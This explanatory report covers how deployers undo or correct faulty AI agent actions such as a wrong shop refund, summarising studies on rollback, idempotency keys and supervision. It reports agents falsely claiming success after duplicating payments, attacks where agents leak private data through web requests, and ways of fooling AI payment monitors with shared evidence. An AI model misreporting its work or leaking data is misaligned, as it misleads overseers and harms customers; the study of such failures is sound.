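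The *email* can almost never be recalled. According to Microsoft's support page, Outlook users can recall a message only if the recipient has a work or school account in the same organisation and has not opened it. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced an extension to other organisations from mid-August 2026, but it is off by default and the recipient's organisation must list the sender's as trusted. Neither form of recall works for a shop that writes to a customer's private address. Outlook.com's "undo send" option holds messages for up to 30 seconds before sending them and cannot retrieve them afterwards.

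Applying the R classes to these effects gives the following:

| Effect | Class | Who can still undo it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger entry | R1, until an outsider receives it | An employee with the earlier value | Restore or correct the entry |
| Payment | R2 if repayment is assured, otherwise R3 | An employee during the cancellation window; afterwards the processor or the customer | Cancel the refund, or recover £432 |
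| Email | R4 | Nobody, once it has left | Send a correction |

### Permission for the whole, remedies for the parts

A single call produces all three effects, so before the call the shop can only allow or refuse the refund as a whole. The worst effect should therefore decide whether the agent may act alone. An average would be misleading, because it would rate a call that changes nine internal records and emails a customer's medical details to a stranger as mostly reversible, although the disclosure cannot be undone. Waghmare and Sufi apply the worst-effect rule by giving each call the class of its highest applicable effect, and POLAR's weakest-step score has the same result.

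The R classes have an exception that matters for the refund. When a change triggers a notification, Waghmare and Sufi classify the call by the change alone. A refund that automatically sends a confirmation email would get the class of the payment, but an agent that sends the same email in a separate call would be making an R4 call, even though the customer reads the same wrong figure either way. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance, and a cautious deployer would count the automatic email too.

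A call can have a worse effect than its label suggests. Fetching a web page is R0 on its own, but an agent that has already read private data can leak it in the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi wrote a rule that raises such calls to R4 and applied it to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rule would have required approval in all 29 successful attacks for which they could identify the action involved, while a simple rule that requires approval before every write would have done so in 18. The difference of 11 came entirely from treating web requests as possible leaks.

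Basing approval on an action's worst effect interrupts people even in harmless runs. Across 1,209 such runs, the classes would have led to 1,904 approval requests, slightly more than the 1,895 under the simple rule. The replay also could not show whether people would have approved the right calls.

After the call, the effect that is hardest to undo should no longer determine how the others are handled. If the shop treated the whole refund as irreversible because the email cannot be unsent, it would leave a wrong ledger entry in place and might miss the short window for cancelling the payment. It should cancel the payment first, since that window closes soonest, and can correct the ledger and write to the customer afterwards. The interface in *Task-State Governance* applies the same principle. Before a user rolls back a task, it shows which steps the rollback would restore and marks the effects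 it cannot automatically compensate for, so that the user does not mistake a partial undo for a complete one.

The shop can also change the tools so that fewer effects are irreversible. Zhai and colleagues regard this as the only way to lower the unavoidable costs of undoing an action, and suggest adding compensating functions, making actions reversible by default and postponing irreversible steps. The shop could separate the email from the refund and hold the email until someone has compared the amount with the order. The agent would then need approval for a smaller step, and if an employee found a wrong figure, the customer would not yet have received it.

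## When is it enough to correct part of the result?

Partial correction is enough when four conditions hold:

- The fault lies in a part of the result that the deployer can separate from the rest, such as one amount or one paragraph.
- The deployer knows the right value.
- Nobody has used the wrong value, or the deployer can correct those uses as well.
- The agent had authority for the rest of the action.

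The shop's £480 refund meets the first two conditions, because only the amount was wrong and the order shows it should have been £48. The third takes more work to establish, since the wrong figure may already be in the day's sales report, the accountants' copy of the ledger and the customer's inbox. The refund meets the fourth if the agent was allowed to refund £48 without asking. If nobody knew the right value, the shop couldn't correct the entry, but it could mark it as disputed so that others stop relying on it.

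The deployer should also confirm that there is a fault, because a complaint can be mistaken. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests what agents do when someone falsely tells them they made an error. In one scenario, the agent has made a valid bank transfer, and the test records whether it reverses the transfer and sends a replacement to an unverified account. In another, the agent has correctly updated a programming tool, and if it reverts the update, later software builds run on the old version. If an agent makes a needless correction and then damages related work, the paper counts that damage as a separate kind of harm. An employee who receives a complaint about a refund should therefore check the complaint against the original order before telling the agent to fix anything.

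### Editing one field

Suppose that the agent entered a delivery date of 21 May for an order due on 12 May. An employee can correct the date in four steps:

1. Find the record by its order number.
2. Check that the date is still 21 May, the value the agent wrote.
3. Change it to 12 May.
4. Read the record again, and log the old value, the new value and the reason for the change.

The second and third steps should be a single database command that sets the date to 12 May where the order number is 5512 and the date is 21 May. If a colleague has since agreed a different date with the customer, the command finds no matching record and changes nothing. With two separate commands, the colleague could make that change between the check and the correction. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, notes this gap and adds that closing it depends on what the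 outside service's interface allows.

Waghmare and Sufi tried a conditional update of this kind in SQLite, with two fixtures (prepared test cases) for each situation. The agent's change was already final, so the database's ordinary rollback command could not undo it. A conditional update that used the saved earlier value restored the row in both fixtures, and did the same in both fixtures where someone had since edited a different row. When someone had since edited the same row, the update matched nothing and left the later value in place in both fixtures. The researchers were restoring an old value, but the same command can write a new, correct one.

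### Merging changes to a file

A document may contain both the agent's error and a colleague's later work. For example, the agent changes the return period on the shop's policy page from 30 days to 3, and a colleague then adds a new return address further down. Restoring the old file would fix the period but delete the address.

A *three-way merge* avoids this by comparing three versions of the file: the copy saved before the agent's edit, the file as the agent left it, and the file as it is now. The first two show what the agent changed, and the last two show what others have changed since. If the two sets of changes are in different places, the software removes the agent's and keeps the rest. If they overlap, a person has to decide. When most of the agent's edit was right, the shop can correct the number in a copy of the agent's version and use that in place of the saved copy, so that the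 merge removes only the error.

Waghmare and Sufi compared this method with two simpler ones. They used four versions of a text file, which differed only in their characters and line endings:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original text back, 4 of 4 | Original text back, 4 of 4 | Original text back, 4 of 4 |
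| Someone edited a separate paragraph | Later work erased, 4 of 4 | Nothing restored, later work kept, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit removed, later work kept, 4 of 4 |
| Someone edited the same line | Later work erased, 4 of 4 | Nothing restored, later work kept, 4 of 4 | Nothing restored, later work kept, 4 of 4 |

In another scenario, the software could not save a copy before the agent's edit, and it withheld the edit in all 12 trials. Where the table has "nothing restored", the method left the decision to a person, and the agent's error stays in the file until that person acts. For a policy page that customers are reading, the shop would need to set a short deadline for that decision.

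Some working tools restore whole files. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent with a one-command undo. The command finds the files that differ from a saved snapshot and restores the old versions. This suits a programmer who works alone and notices the mistake at once. If a colleague had edited one of those files in the meantime, the command as described would also discard that edit.

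A merge also compares only text. If the colleague had added a sentence telling customers to hurry because they have three days, the merge would restore the 30 days but keep that sentence, since the two edits do not overlap.

### Protecting later work in Git and SQLite

The same problem arises with changes that have no text to merge. Waghmare and Sufi ran 16 scenarios with Git and SQLite tools, again with two fixtures each. In one scenario, the agent saved a set of changes to a code repository (a *commit*), and another contributor then saved their own. The usual undo command goes back one commit, so in both fixtures it removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file was still on the disk. A guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest postponed the undo both times. A correction should therefore identify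 the faulty change by its ID, because the latest change may be someone else's.

In both SQLite fixtures, dropping the agent's new table returned the database to its starting state but also destroyed a row that a colleague had added later. A guard that checked for later rows blocked the drop both times. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test of any recovery method must check separately whether the mistaken effect is gone and whether later legitimate work is still there.

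An opposite command may also fail to undo an action because it lacks the necessary information. In Git, a programmer can choose a version of a file for the next commit and then keep editing the file. In both fixtures, after the agent cleared that choice, adding the file again selected the newer working version instead of the chosen one. Only a saved copy of the chosen version would have made it possible to restore the programmer's selection.

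These counts are very small, and the researchers chose the scenarios to expose particular failures, so the counts do not show how often such failures occur. A complete repeat of the Git and SQLite tests gave identical results, as expected from software that does the same thing each time. The later edits always came before the repair began, so the tests do not show whether the guards work when a colleague saves a change during the repair. The guards and the merge were part of the researchers' test code, so a deployer that adopts their classification software would have to supply its own.

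*EvoUndo* (2026) tests selective undo on a larger scale, using changes to an agent's harness, the software that surrounds the model and connects it to its tools. A language model wrote a recovery program for each change in advance, and the program then had to undo that change while keeping a later, legitimate one. The programs succeeded in 243 of 300 cases (81.0%) when the two changes affected different parts of the harness, but in only 131 of 300 (43.7%) when they affected the same part. Restoring a full snapshot cannot pass this test because it removes both changes. As in the file experiment, separate changes were much easier to undo individually, but some attempts still failed.

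### Why accountants and doctors leave the error visible

The shop could overwrite the £480 in its ledger, but accountants usually correct a posted entry by adding another. North Carolina's Office of the State Controller (NCOSC) requires this in its procedure for the state's financial system. Once a journal entry has been approved and posted, a user who wants to change or remove it has to reverse it, which updates the account balances.

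An offsetting entry also keeps the ledger consistent with the bank while the shop waits for its money. If the shop simply replaced £480 with £48, the ledger would show £432 more in the bank than there is. The following entries avoid that:

| Entry | Refunds | Owed by the customer | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's refund | £480 | £0 | −£480 |
| Correction on discovery | −£432 | £432 | £0 |
| The customer repays | £0 | −£432 | £432 |
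| Total | £48 | £0 | −£48 |

The ledger is accurate after every line from the correction onwards. If the customer never repays, it correctly shows a debt of £432.

Medical records follow a similar principle. CMS is the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. It sets three requirements for corrected records that providers submit to its reviewers. The record must permanently mark the correction, give its date and author, and identify all the original content without deleting any. Palmetto GBA, a contractor that processes Medicare claims, explains in *Entries in Medical Records* that electronic systems must reliably distinguish the original content from the modified content. On paper, according to CGS Medicare (2016), another such contractor, the author strikes through the error with a single line so that it remains legible. Reviewers disregard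 entries that break these rules, even if the provider then loses the payment.

A separate US privacy rule, section 164.526 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), covers corrections that patients request. A provider that accepts such a request must at least identify the affected records and attach the amendment or link to it, and must also inform the patient. The section was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 45*.

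A visible amendment preserves the reason for decisions people made before the error was corrected. If a doctor avoided penicillin because of a false allergy entry, deleting the entry would make the choice of another drug look like a mistake. A visible amendment also makes it harder for whoever caused the error to hide it, which matters when an agent can write to the records. A deployer can still overwrite a field that only needs to hold the current value, such as a delivery date, if a separate log keeps the old value.

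The drawback is that someone may read the original entry and miss the correction. An agent that searches a customer's file for "refund" could find the original £480 and use it. People and software should therefore see the corrected value by default and be able to reach the original in one step.

### Telling those who received the wrong information

A correction inside the shop's systems does not reach people who already have the wrong figure, so the shop has to write to each recipient on its list of effects. It should identify the earlier message, give both the wrong and the right value, and explain what the recipient has to do. "Your refund confirmation of 3 March gave £480. The correct amount is £48" is more useful than a new confirmation of £48, which the customer might take for a second refund.

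The shop should normally correct its own records before it writes to customers, or a customer who logs in to check will still see £480. But if someone is about to act on the error, the shop should tell them first. For example, it should tell the accountants before they file a tax return, even if the ledger is still wrong.

### Copies and consequences of the error

The main objection to partial correction is that it may fix the error where someone noticed it but leave its copies and consequences in place. Deployers may well stop too early, since people tend to prefer targeted repairs. For example, if the shop's daily report subtracts refunds from sales, its total is £432 too low, and correcting the ledger does not change a report the shop has already produced.

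Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, studied this problem in agents' memories, the notes agents keep from one conversation to the next. They summarise it as "fault removal is not state recovery". They built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support in which a false, outdated or misattributed note had changed the agent's answer and at least one other thing. They identified the faulty notes for every repair method. Deleting every note the agent had retrieved produced a correct new answer in only 34.0% of cases and destroyed about a fifth of the sound notes.

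The researchers' own method follows recorded links from the faulty note to everything that used it, keeps whatever another source supports, and redoes only the steps that affect the answer. It gave a correct answer in 85.3% of cases and kept every sound note. However, when the researchers repeated the last request with the repaired memory, 26.6% of the repaired cases failed, and the failure rate was 78.1% for outdated notes. Redoing every step that could be redone lowered the overall failure rate to 7.1%, but took an average of 24 model calls per case instead of about 6.

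The method's check for sound sources does not explain the relapses. The check would keep a travel plan with a destination and a budget, for example, even if a sound source supported only the destination. But the failure rate was almost the same (26.5%) when the researchers removed the check and treated everything linked to the fault as unsupported. The results come from a single run with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and from errors that the researchers planted. They also concern only the agent's own memory, and the method cannot undo effects outside it, so we can learn little about refunds from the percentages. They do show that a correct answer immediately after a repair is weak evidence that the repair will last.

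A deployer can answer the objection by tracing where the wrong value went. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* suggests combining the links that a system declares with logs of what programs actually read, and rechecking more work when those links are uncertain. It cites a database method called Delete and Rederive, which removes every result that might depend on a changed fact and then restores those that other facts still support. The shop could likewise withdraw every report it produced between the refund and the correction, and reissue each one after checking it against the corrected ledger.

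Searching for "480" in exports, saved reports and the agent's memory also helps, because it finds copies that no log recorded. Only tracing or recalculation can find totals, averages or decisions based on the number.

The deployer should then repeat a task that would expose the error, using a new session so that the agent cannot rely on the conversation in which someone corrected it. For example, the shop could ask the agent how much it has refunded on the order. *StateWise* (2026), which deals with faulty records that agents consult before acting, sets a stricter test by requiring every later task in a sequence to finish correctly and safely. Crediting the repair for that result also requires evidence that those tasks retrieved the corrected record, because an agent might give the right answer from another source while the faulty record remains in place. *StateWise* also requires that the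 repair leave records outside its scope unchanged, which the shop can check by comparing the other ledger entries before and after the correction.

These checks take time, and for a £48 refund they may cost more than the error. The shop can limit them to the places where the figure could have been used. If it finds the mistake within a minute and the log shows that nothing has read the entry, it probably needs to check only the ledger, the payment and the email. If the entry has stood for a month and the logs do not show which programs read it, the shop cannot establish the third condition. It then has to recheck everything that may have used the figure, even though only one number was wrong.

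## When should the action be run again, and under what supervision?

A deployer can run an action again when the first attempt had no effect, when someone has already removed its effects, or when a repeat does no harm. Setting a delivery date to 12 May twice is harmless because the date stays the same, but refunding £48 twice gives the customer £96. Even a safe second run can fail in the same way as the first, so the deployer also has to decide what to change and who will check the second run.

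### A payment whose acknowledgement is lost

Suppose the shop's agent correctly asks the payment company to refund £48, but the request times out. The request may never have reached the company, in which case the agent can safely send it again. The company may have paid but its reply may have been lost, in which case a second request would pay the customer twice. Or the request may still be waiting in a queue. The agent sees the same error message in all three cases.

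The agent should therefore first ask the payment company which refunds it has made on the order. If the £48 refund is among them, the agent can go on to the ledger entry.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle a lost reply in 12 workflows on simulated business services, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer. Each trial paired a fault-free run with one in which the service carried out a request but its reply never reached the agent. Agents running on two small Llama models completed 83.54% of the fault-free runs. Among the pairs in which the agent completed the fault-free run, it recovered from the lost reply in only 46.72%.

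That average covers three methods of recovery. Agents that simply resent the request, up to three times, recovered in 42.77% of those pairs and duplicated an effect in 53.33% of all trials. Newer models did not solve the problem, because a timeout does not indicate whether the money moved. Blind retries caused duplicates in 65.62% of trials with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51.25% with Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

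The agent's own logs helped little, for the same reason. A reduced version of EvoUndo that logged each request locally but could not query the service recovered in 43.89% of pairs, about the same as blind retry.

The damage also depended on the service. In five workflows without protection against repeats, blind retries caused a duplicate in all 400 trials. They caused none in a workflow that changed a database's structure, because the database rejected the repeated change.

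Sah and colleagues then varied the moment of the fault. For four workflows and the two newer models, agents recovered in the following shares of the pairs where they had managed the fault-free run:

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change, before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 77.17% | 0.00% | 43.13% |
| Check the service, then retry if needed | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

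Checking made a large difference once the service had finished its change, but it brought no benefit when nothing had changed yet. In that case, no method caused a duplicate in any of the 3,028 pairs, across all 12 workflows, where the agent could do the task. This supports simply repeating the action when the deployer knows that the first attempt had no effect.

Faults in the middle of a change were the hardest to handle. In a cloud deployment, the agent checked and found that the new version of the service already existed, so it skipped that step, switched the traffic over and succeeded every time. Checking did not solve the problem in the other three workflows. In one, Git had left a lock file that blocked further work, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it. A deployer may therefore need a repair before it can run the action again, even when it knows exactly what is wrong.

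Sah and colleagues added the checking method after their main experiment. They tested few workflows, and repeating each one many times does not make up for that. The services were simulated, with one fault in each run. The exact percentages may not carry over to a real payment system, but the advantage of checking after a lost reply makes sense, since only the service's records can show whether it paid.

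### When the first request is still on its way

A check can also mislead. Suppose the agent looks at 10:43, finds no refund and sends a second request at 10:44. The first request then leaves its queue at 10:45, and the company pays both refunds.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) distinguishes this case from an ordinary lost reply. When the agent could immediately see what had happened, leading models told to act exactly once duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. The same models duplicated it in 56% of episodes when the request was still in progress, and in 74% when the network had delivered the request twice. In the first situation the choice of model mattered most, while in the other two the design of the tool did.

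Li also proves that if a request can arrive late, checking alone cannot guarantee a single effect unless there is a limit on how long the request can take. If the payment company promises to process or reject every request within two minutes, the agent can wait two minutes, check, and retry. Without such a limit, any waiting time may be too short. In Li's tests with occasional very long delays, attaching an idempotency key to every change lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, a better result than even an hour of waiting per episode.

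The agent reported success in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, so the shop should count the payments on the order itself rather than rely on the agent's report.

### Idempotency keys

An *idempotency key* is an identifier that the shop sends with a request so that the service carries it out only once, even if it receives several copies. The shop might send its refund request with the key "return-7731". The payment company stores the key with the result, and if another request arrives with the same key, it sends back the stored result without paying again. This works even if the first request is late or the network delivers it twice.

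The key works only if the service supports it. In the 12 workflows that Sah and colleagues tested, only three services did. Agents that used keys recovered from every lost reply on those three and caused no duplicates, but on the others they caused as many as before. After the researchers added support to all 12 services, recovery with the two newer models rose from 33.20% to 97.24%, and the duplicates disappeared. Of the 21 failures that remained, 17 came from empty or invalid model responses before any tool call. In the other four, the service stopped the duplicate, but the agent failed to finish the rest of the task.

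Keys can also fail when software calculates them from the wording of a request. Sah and colleagues' software derived each key from the task, the tool and the values in the call, so an identical call gets the same key even after a restart. But a restarted agent often writes its request anew. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the new request may differ in content and form, so the old key no longer matches. If the agent first gives the reason as "damaged item" and after the restart writes "item arrived damaged", the calculation may produce a new key, and the company pays again. The paper cites a security analysis of five agent frameworks in which restoring an agent to an earlier point led to a double payment.

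The service can also block a legitimate request. A customer who returns two identical £48 items from one order is entitled to two refunds, but if the agent's two requests are identical, they get the same key, and the service treats the second as a copy. Sah and colleagues assume in their calculation that this does not happen within a task.

The shop can avoid both errors by creating the key before the agent writes anything. It could give each returned item its own number, store that number outside the agent's session, and attach it to every attempt to refund that item. The wording of the agent's request then doesn't matter. If the shop reverses a faulty refund, the correct refund needs a new key, or the payment company may mistake it for a copy of the faulty one.

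### What the agent should know about the first attempt

Before the action is run again, someone has to decide what the agent's record will show about the first run. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that deleting the error from the record or overwriting it with the right answer can make matters worse.

Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals or venues. The researchers saved 319 situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value. They left the grid as it was, changed only the record, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They then measured how many of the next few unfinished entries, usually three, were right at the end:

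| Record given to the model | Entries right at the end |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.13% |
| Unchanged, plus a note without useful content | 50.57% |
| Unchanged, plus a truthful note that names the error and gives the correct value | 65.78% |
| Falsified to show that the agent had already entered the correct value | 43.70% |

The last two records both contained the correct value, but the note helped, while the falsified record did worse than no edit. One plausible explanation is that an agent does not return to an entry marked as done. But most of the loss was in other entries, which Pakhomov and colleagues cannot explain.

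The experiment does not isolate the effect of truth, because the note also differed in its apparent author and position, and it stated that work remained. Writing the note required a verified correct value, and most of its benefit was at the one entry it named, so a deployer that knows only that something went wrong should expect less benefit.

The second experiment took place in AppWorld. The researchers stopped an agent just after it had written something to a database. They then chose independently whether the change was still in the database and whether the agent's receipt reported success or failure. Two models finished the tasks at these rates:

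| State of the database | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change absent | 28.46% | 45.38% |
| Change present | 48.85% | 38.46% |

In each row, the models did better with the true receipt. When an acknowledgement is lost, software that turns the timeout into "the operation failed" may be giving the agent a false receipt. In the tasks where the original step had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51.25% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 3.75% after a true success receipt. Software should therefore report the outcome of a timed-out operation as unknown.

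The wording may explain part of this result, because the failure receipt included an explicit statement that no data had changed. However, Pakhomov and colleagues extended the test from two models to eight, and in six of the eight, the value of a success receipt clearly depended on the state of the database.

False receipts of this kind also occur without a researcher's intervention. The first experiment took its situations from runs in which agents declared 1,074 tasks finished. In 393 of those tasks, the grid held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed.

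For the shop, this means keeping the history and adding what has changed. After reversing the £480 refund, it could write: "The £480 refund on this order was wrong. We recovered all of it on 4 March. The customer is still owed £48."

### Why a restart can repeat the mistake

Simply restarting the agent often leaves the cause of the mistake in place. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

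An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by changing their plan or trying again, but none of these responses fully removed the error. Often the agent changed its next step but kept the false belief behind the error, so the same problem returned in another form.

The researchers judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and a restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions. For example, if the shop tells the agent to enter refunds in pence but the payment tool takes pounds, a restored agent will enter the wrong amount again.

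These are judgements about what would have happened, since nobody reran the agents. Anthropic's model Claude classified the runs using a written protocol, and the study didn't measure how closely people would agree with its classifications. The tasks were mostly question answering and programming in isolated environments, so the results can explain why an agent repeats a mistake, but they don't show how well it would redo an action such as a refund.

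*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* offers a way to change the second attempt by restoring the environment and the agent's conversation to an earlier point while keeping some information in a separate memory. That memory holds the goal, facts about how the environment works, the routes earlier attempts took, and an analysis of the last failure. It leaves out claims about the current state, and the agent must recheck anything that depended on an action it has since undone.

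After reversing the £480 refund, for example, the shop could keep the fact that the tool expects pounds, but not "the ledger shows £480" as a current fact.

On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, combining rollback with retained lessons worked better than using either alone. With the model DeepSeek-V3, agents succeeded in 76.75% of tasks with both, 69.37% with rollback only, 70.48% with lessons only and 67.89% with no recovery method. Across three test sets and three models, *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* reports the highest success rate for the combination in eight of nine settings. In the exception, on a set of general assistant tasks, a method that only reflects on errors scored 52.63% and the combination scored 50.66%.

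All three test sets let the researchers return to an earlier state and try again. An organization that can only compensate for an effect, not undo it, can still use the lessons part of the method, as long as the new record shows what remains of the effect.

### Forms of supervision

A *dry run* lets someone inspect the second attempt before it has any effect. The agent prepares the refund, ledger entry and email, and the software holds all three until an employee checks the recipient and amount against the original order and releases them. A wrong value is easy to spot this way, but a dry run cannot show whether the payment company will accept the request.

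As with correcting a single field, something may change between the check and the action. Wang, Wen and colleagues warn that the approved request itself can change. The shop should therefore tie the approval to the exact amount, recipient and order, and ask again if any of them changes.

*Approval of each consequential step* suits a longer task in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. The agent can look things up freely but has to stop for approval before every payment, deletion or message. The employee then sees actual results, which a dry run can only predict. But the employee may not pay attention to the right details. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks and did not look for evidence that would reveal the particular fault. An approval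 screen for a refund should therefore show the original order and the fault that prompted the second run, not just a button next to "Refund £48?"

The shop can also have *a different model or a person carry out the task*. An employee can probably make a single £48 refund in less time than it takes to supervise an agent. A different model is more useful when hundreds of refunds need repeating, but it relies on the record it inherits. In most of Pakhomov and colleagues' tests, a different model took over partway through, and a false receipt could still mislead it.

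Agreement between two models is also weak evidence if both rely on the same source. In the £480 case, a second model that read only the ledger would confirm the wrong amount. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments. In that study, every reliable way of fooling the monitors used evidence that several of them shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%. The second model should therefore have to read the original order.

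A *check of the final state* comes after the run and should use the payment company's own data. For the shop, it has to confirm that the right customer received £48 in total, that the ledger matches, and that the email gave the right amount. It also has to count the individual effects, because a ledger with a single correct entry would look fine even if the customer had received two payments, and two emails with the same correct amount could lead the customer to expect £96. Sah and colleagues checked both the end state and the history of changes for this reason.

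This last check can't prevent a faulty second payment, but it can catch one in time to cancel it. It also takes little effort, so it can be combined with any of the other forms of supervision. For a refund, a dry run followed by a final check would usually be enough, because a refund involves only one consequential decision.

### Can another AI supervise the second run?

An AI supervisor could inspect each consequential step without taking up an employee's time. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether a supervisor's interventions help in a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issued refunds, cancelled orders, adjusted stock and wrote to customers. A supervising model followed each run and reviewed every irreversible action before the agent carried it out. It could let the action proceed or, at most once per run, replace it with another. It was not told whether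 the run was heading for success or failure.

To measure the effect of an intervention, the researchers restored the situation just before it and let the agent continue five times with the supervisor's action and five times with its own original action. The difference in success rates shows how much the intervention contributed. Without this comparison, a supervisor could get credit for runs in which the agent would have recovered anyway.

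The test covered 62 runs heading for failure and 25 heading for success. All five supervisors raised the success rate on the failing runs, by 30.6 to 45.5 percentage points. Each intervened needlessly in one to eight of the 25 good runs, but this changed the average success rate by less than one point. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, gave the best results. Supervision may therefore not require the largest models, but it does require many calls, because a run had 17 irreversible actions on average and each could need a separate decision.

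A model that explains failures well may still be a weaker live supervisor. Canale and Soulis also gave models full records of failed runs and asked each model to name one corrective action. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45.2 points in this test, but its live interventions on the same runs raised it by only 30.6. When supervising live, it tended to step in early and make the agent read another document or order, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. The three other models that took both tests showed no clear difference between them, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

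An individual correction can do harm even when corrections help on average. In one failed run, the acceptance check had flagged only an email to the customer. After reading the whole run, Gemini 3.8 Flash proposed replacing a refund of €2.66 with one of €12.26. The agent failed all five continuations with the proposed refund but succeeded in three of five with its original one. For payments, a supervisor that can hold an action for an employee to review seems safer than one that can issue a different refund itself.

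Canale and Soulis chose runs with fairly predictable outcomes. They kept a failure only if the agent rarely recovered on its own, and a success only if the agent usually succeeded again. False alarms may do more damage in less stable runs, where a small disturbance could decide the outcome. The supervised agents were also small models, and one produced 41 of the 62 failures. A shop that wants to use an AI supervisor should first test it on its own refund cases, including correct ones, and count both the errors it stops and the correct refunds it changes.

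## How does full reversal work, and where does it fail?

Full reversal suits a faulty action that left nothing worth keeping, such as a booking nobody wanted or the deletion of a database. Actions such as refunds usually need both restoration and compensation, because they change the deployer's systems and somebody else's.

### Returning a system to a checkpoint

The simplest checkpoint is a *snapshot*, a copy of a whole disk or database at one moment. To restore it, the deployer replaces the current version with the copy. According to Railway, a cloud-hosting company, its software attaches a new virtual disk containing the backup, disconnects the old disk without deleting it, and waits for the user to review the change before applying it. The old disk is worth keeping because it may hold the only copy of work done after the snapshot.

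A snapshot can return a system only to the moment it was taken, whereas *point-in-time recovery* lets the operator choose the moment. The database logs every change, and the recovery software loads an older full copy and replays the log up to the chosen moment. If an agent deletes the shop's customer list at 10:42, the shop can stop the replay at 10:41.

A snapshot can also capture a busy system halfway through a change. The University of Michigan's *Container Service* warns that databases, message queues and programs that write many files at once may need extra steps to produce a consistent copy. If the shop skips those steps, it might restore a payment without its ledger entry. Under the same guidance, application owners are responsible for arranging separate backups of any outside service their software depends on.

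Restoring the shop's database after the £480 refund would not bring the money back, and it could make recovery harder by erasing the payment number that the bank needs. The shop should therefore copy that number elsewhere before restoring the database, and update the agent's record afterwards so that the agent does not resend old requests.

### Sagas and the order of compensation

Compensation for a chain of steps began as an answer to a performance problem in databases. A long-running transaction holds on to parts of the database, so shorter transactions have to wait. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting the long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that other transactions can run between the steps. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions amend what the finished steps did.

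*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the same scheme to AI agents. Each step Tᵢ has a compensating step Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁. The system undoes later steps first because they may depend on earlier ones.

The disadvantage of a saga is that outsiders can see and act on its intermediate states. Suppose a saga books the last room in a hotel and cancels it ten minutes later. A customer who looked during those ten minutes may have booked elsewhere, and the cancellation does not bring that customer back.

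Software designers later used sagas for tasks that involve several independent services. *Fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas* gives the example of a trip whose bookings are stored in different companies' databases. No single database can roll back the whole trip, so compensation is the only way to reverse it.

### A trip without a car

Suppose an agent books a flight for £300 and a hotel for £200, but then cannot get a rental car, and the traveller has no other way to reach the hotel. The hotel gave a discount that applies only to guests with a flight booking. The agent should therefore cancel the hotel first, because if it cancelled the flight first, the hotel could withdraw the discount and charge a higher fee. With invented fees, the reversal looks like this:

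| Order of cancellation | Paid | Cancellation fee | Money returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hotel | £200 | £20 | £180 |
| 2. Flight | £300 | £60 | £240 |
| Total | £500 | £80 | £420 |

Both cancellations worked, but they left a residue: the traveller has lost £80 and has four entries on a card statement and no trip. Chang and Geng define a compensated workflow as a return to the original state, but in their travel example the agent cancels the flight "with applicable fees", so the traveller does not get back to that state either.

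The fees also affect whether to reverse at all. If another company offers a car for £30 more than planned, taking it is cheaper than cancelling everything. The agent could have avoided the problem by booking the car first, assuming car bookings are free to cancel. When an agent can choose the order of its steps, it should start with those most likely to fail and leave those most expensive to undo until last.

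### How Robust Agent Compensation works

In a conventional saga, a programmer writes the compensating steps in advance. This is difficult with an agent that decides what to do as it goes along, because nobody can anticipate every path it might take. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe software that sits between an agent and its tools and works out the reversal from a log. For the trip, it would proceed as follows:

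1. Before each tool call, RAC writes a log entry with the tool, its inputs and the status "pending". When the call succeeds, RAC adds the output and changes the status to "completed".
2. When the car booking fails, RAC uses error codes and a language model to judge whether the problem is temporary. If it is, RAC tries again, with a pause between attempts.
3. If the retries fail, RAC asks a language model for an alternative, such as another rental company's booking tool, and tries that.
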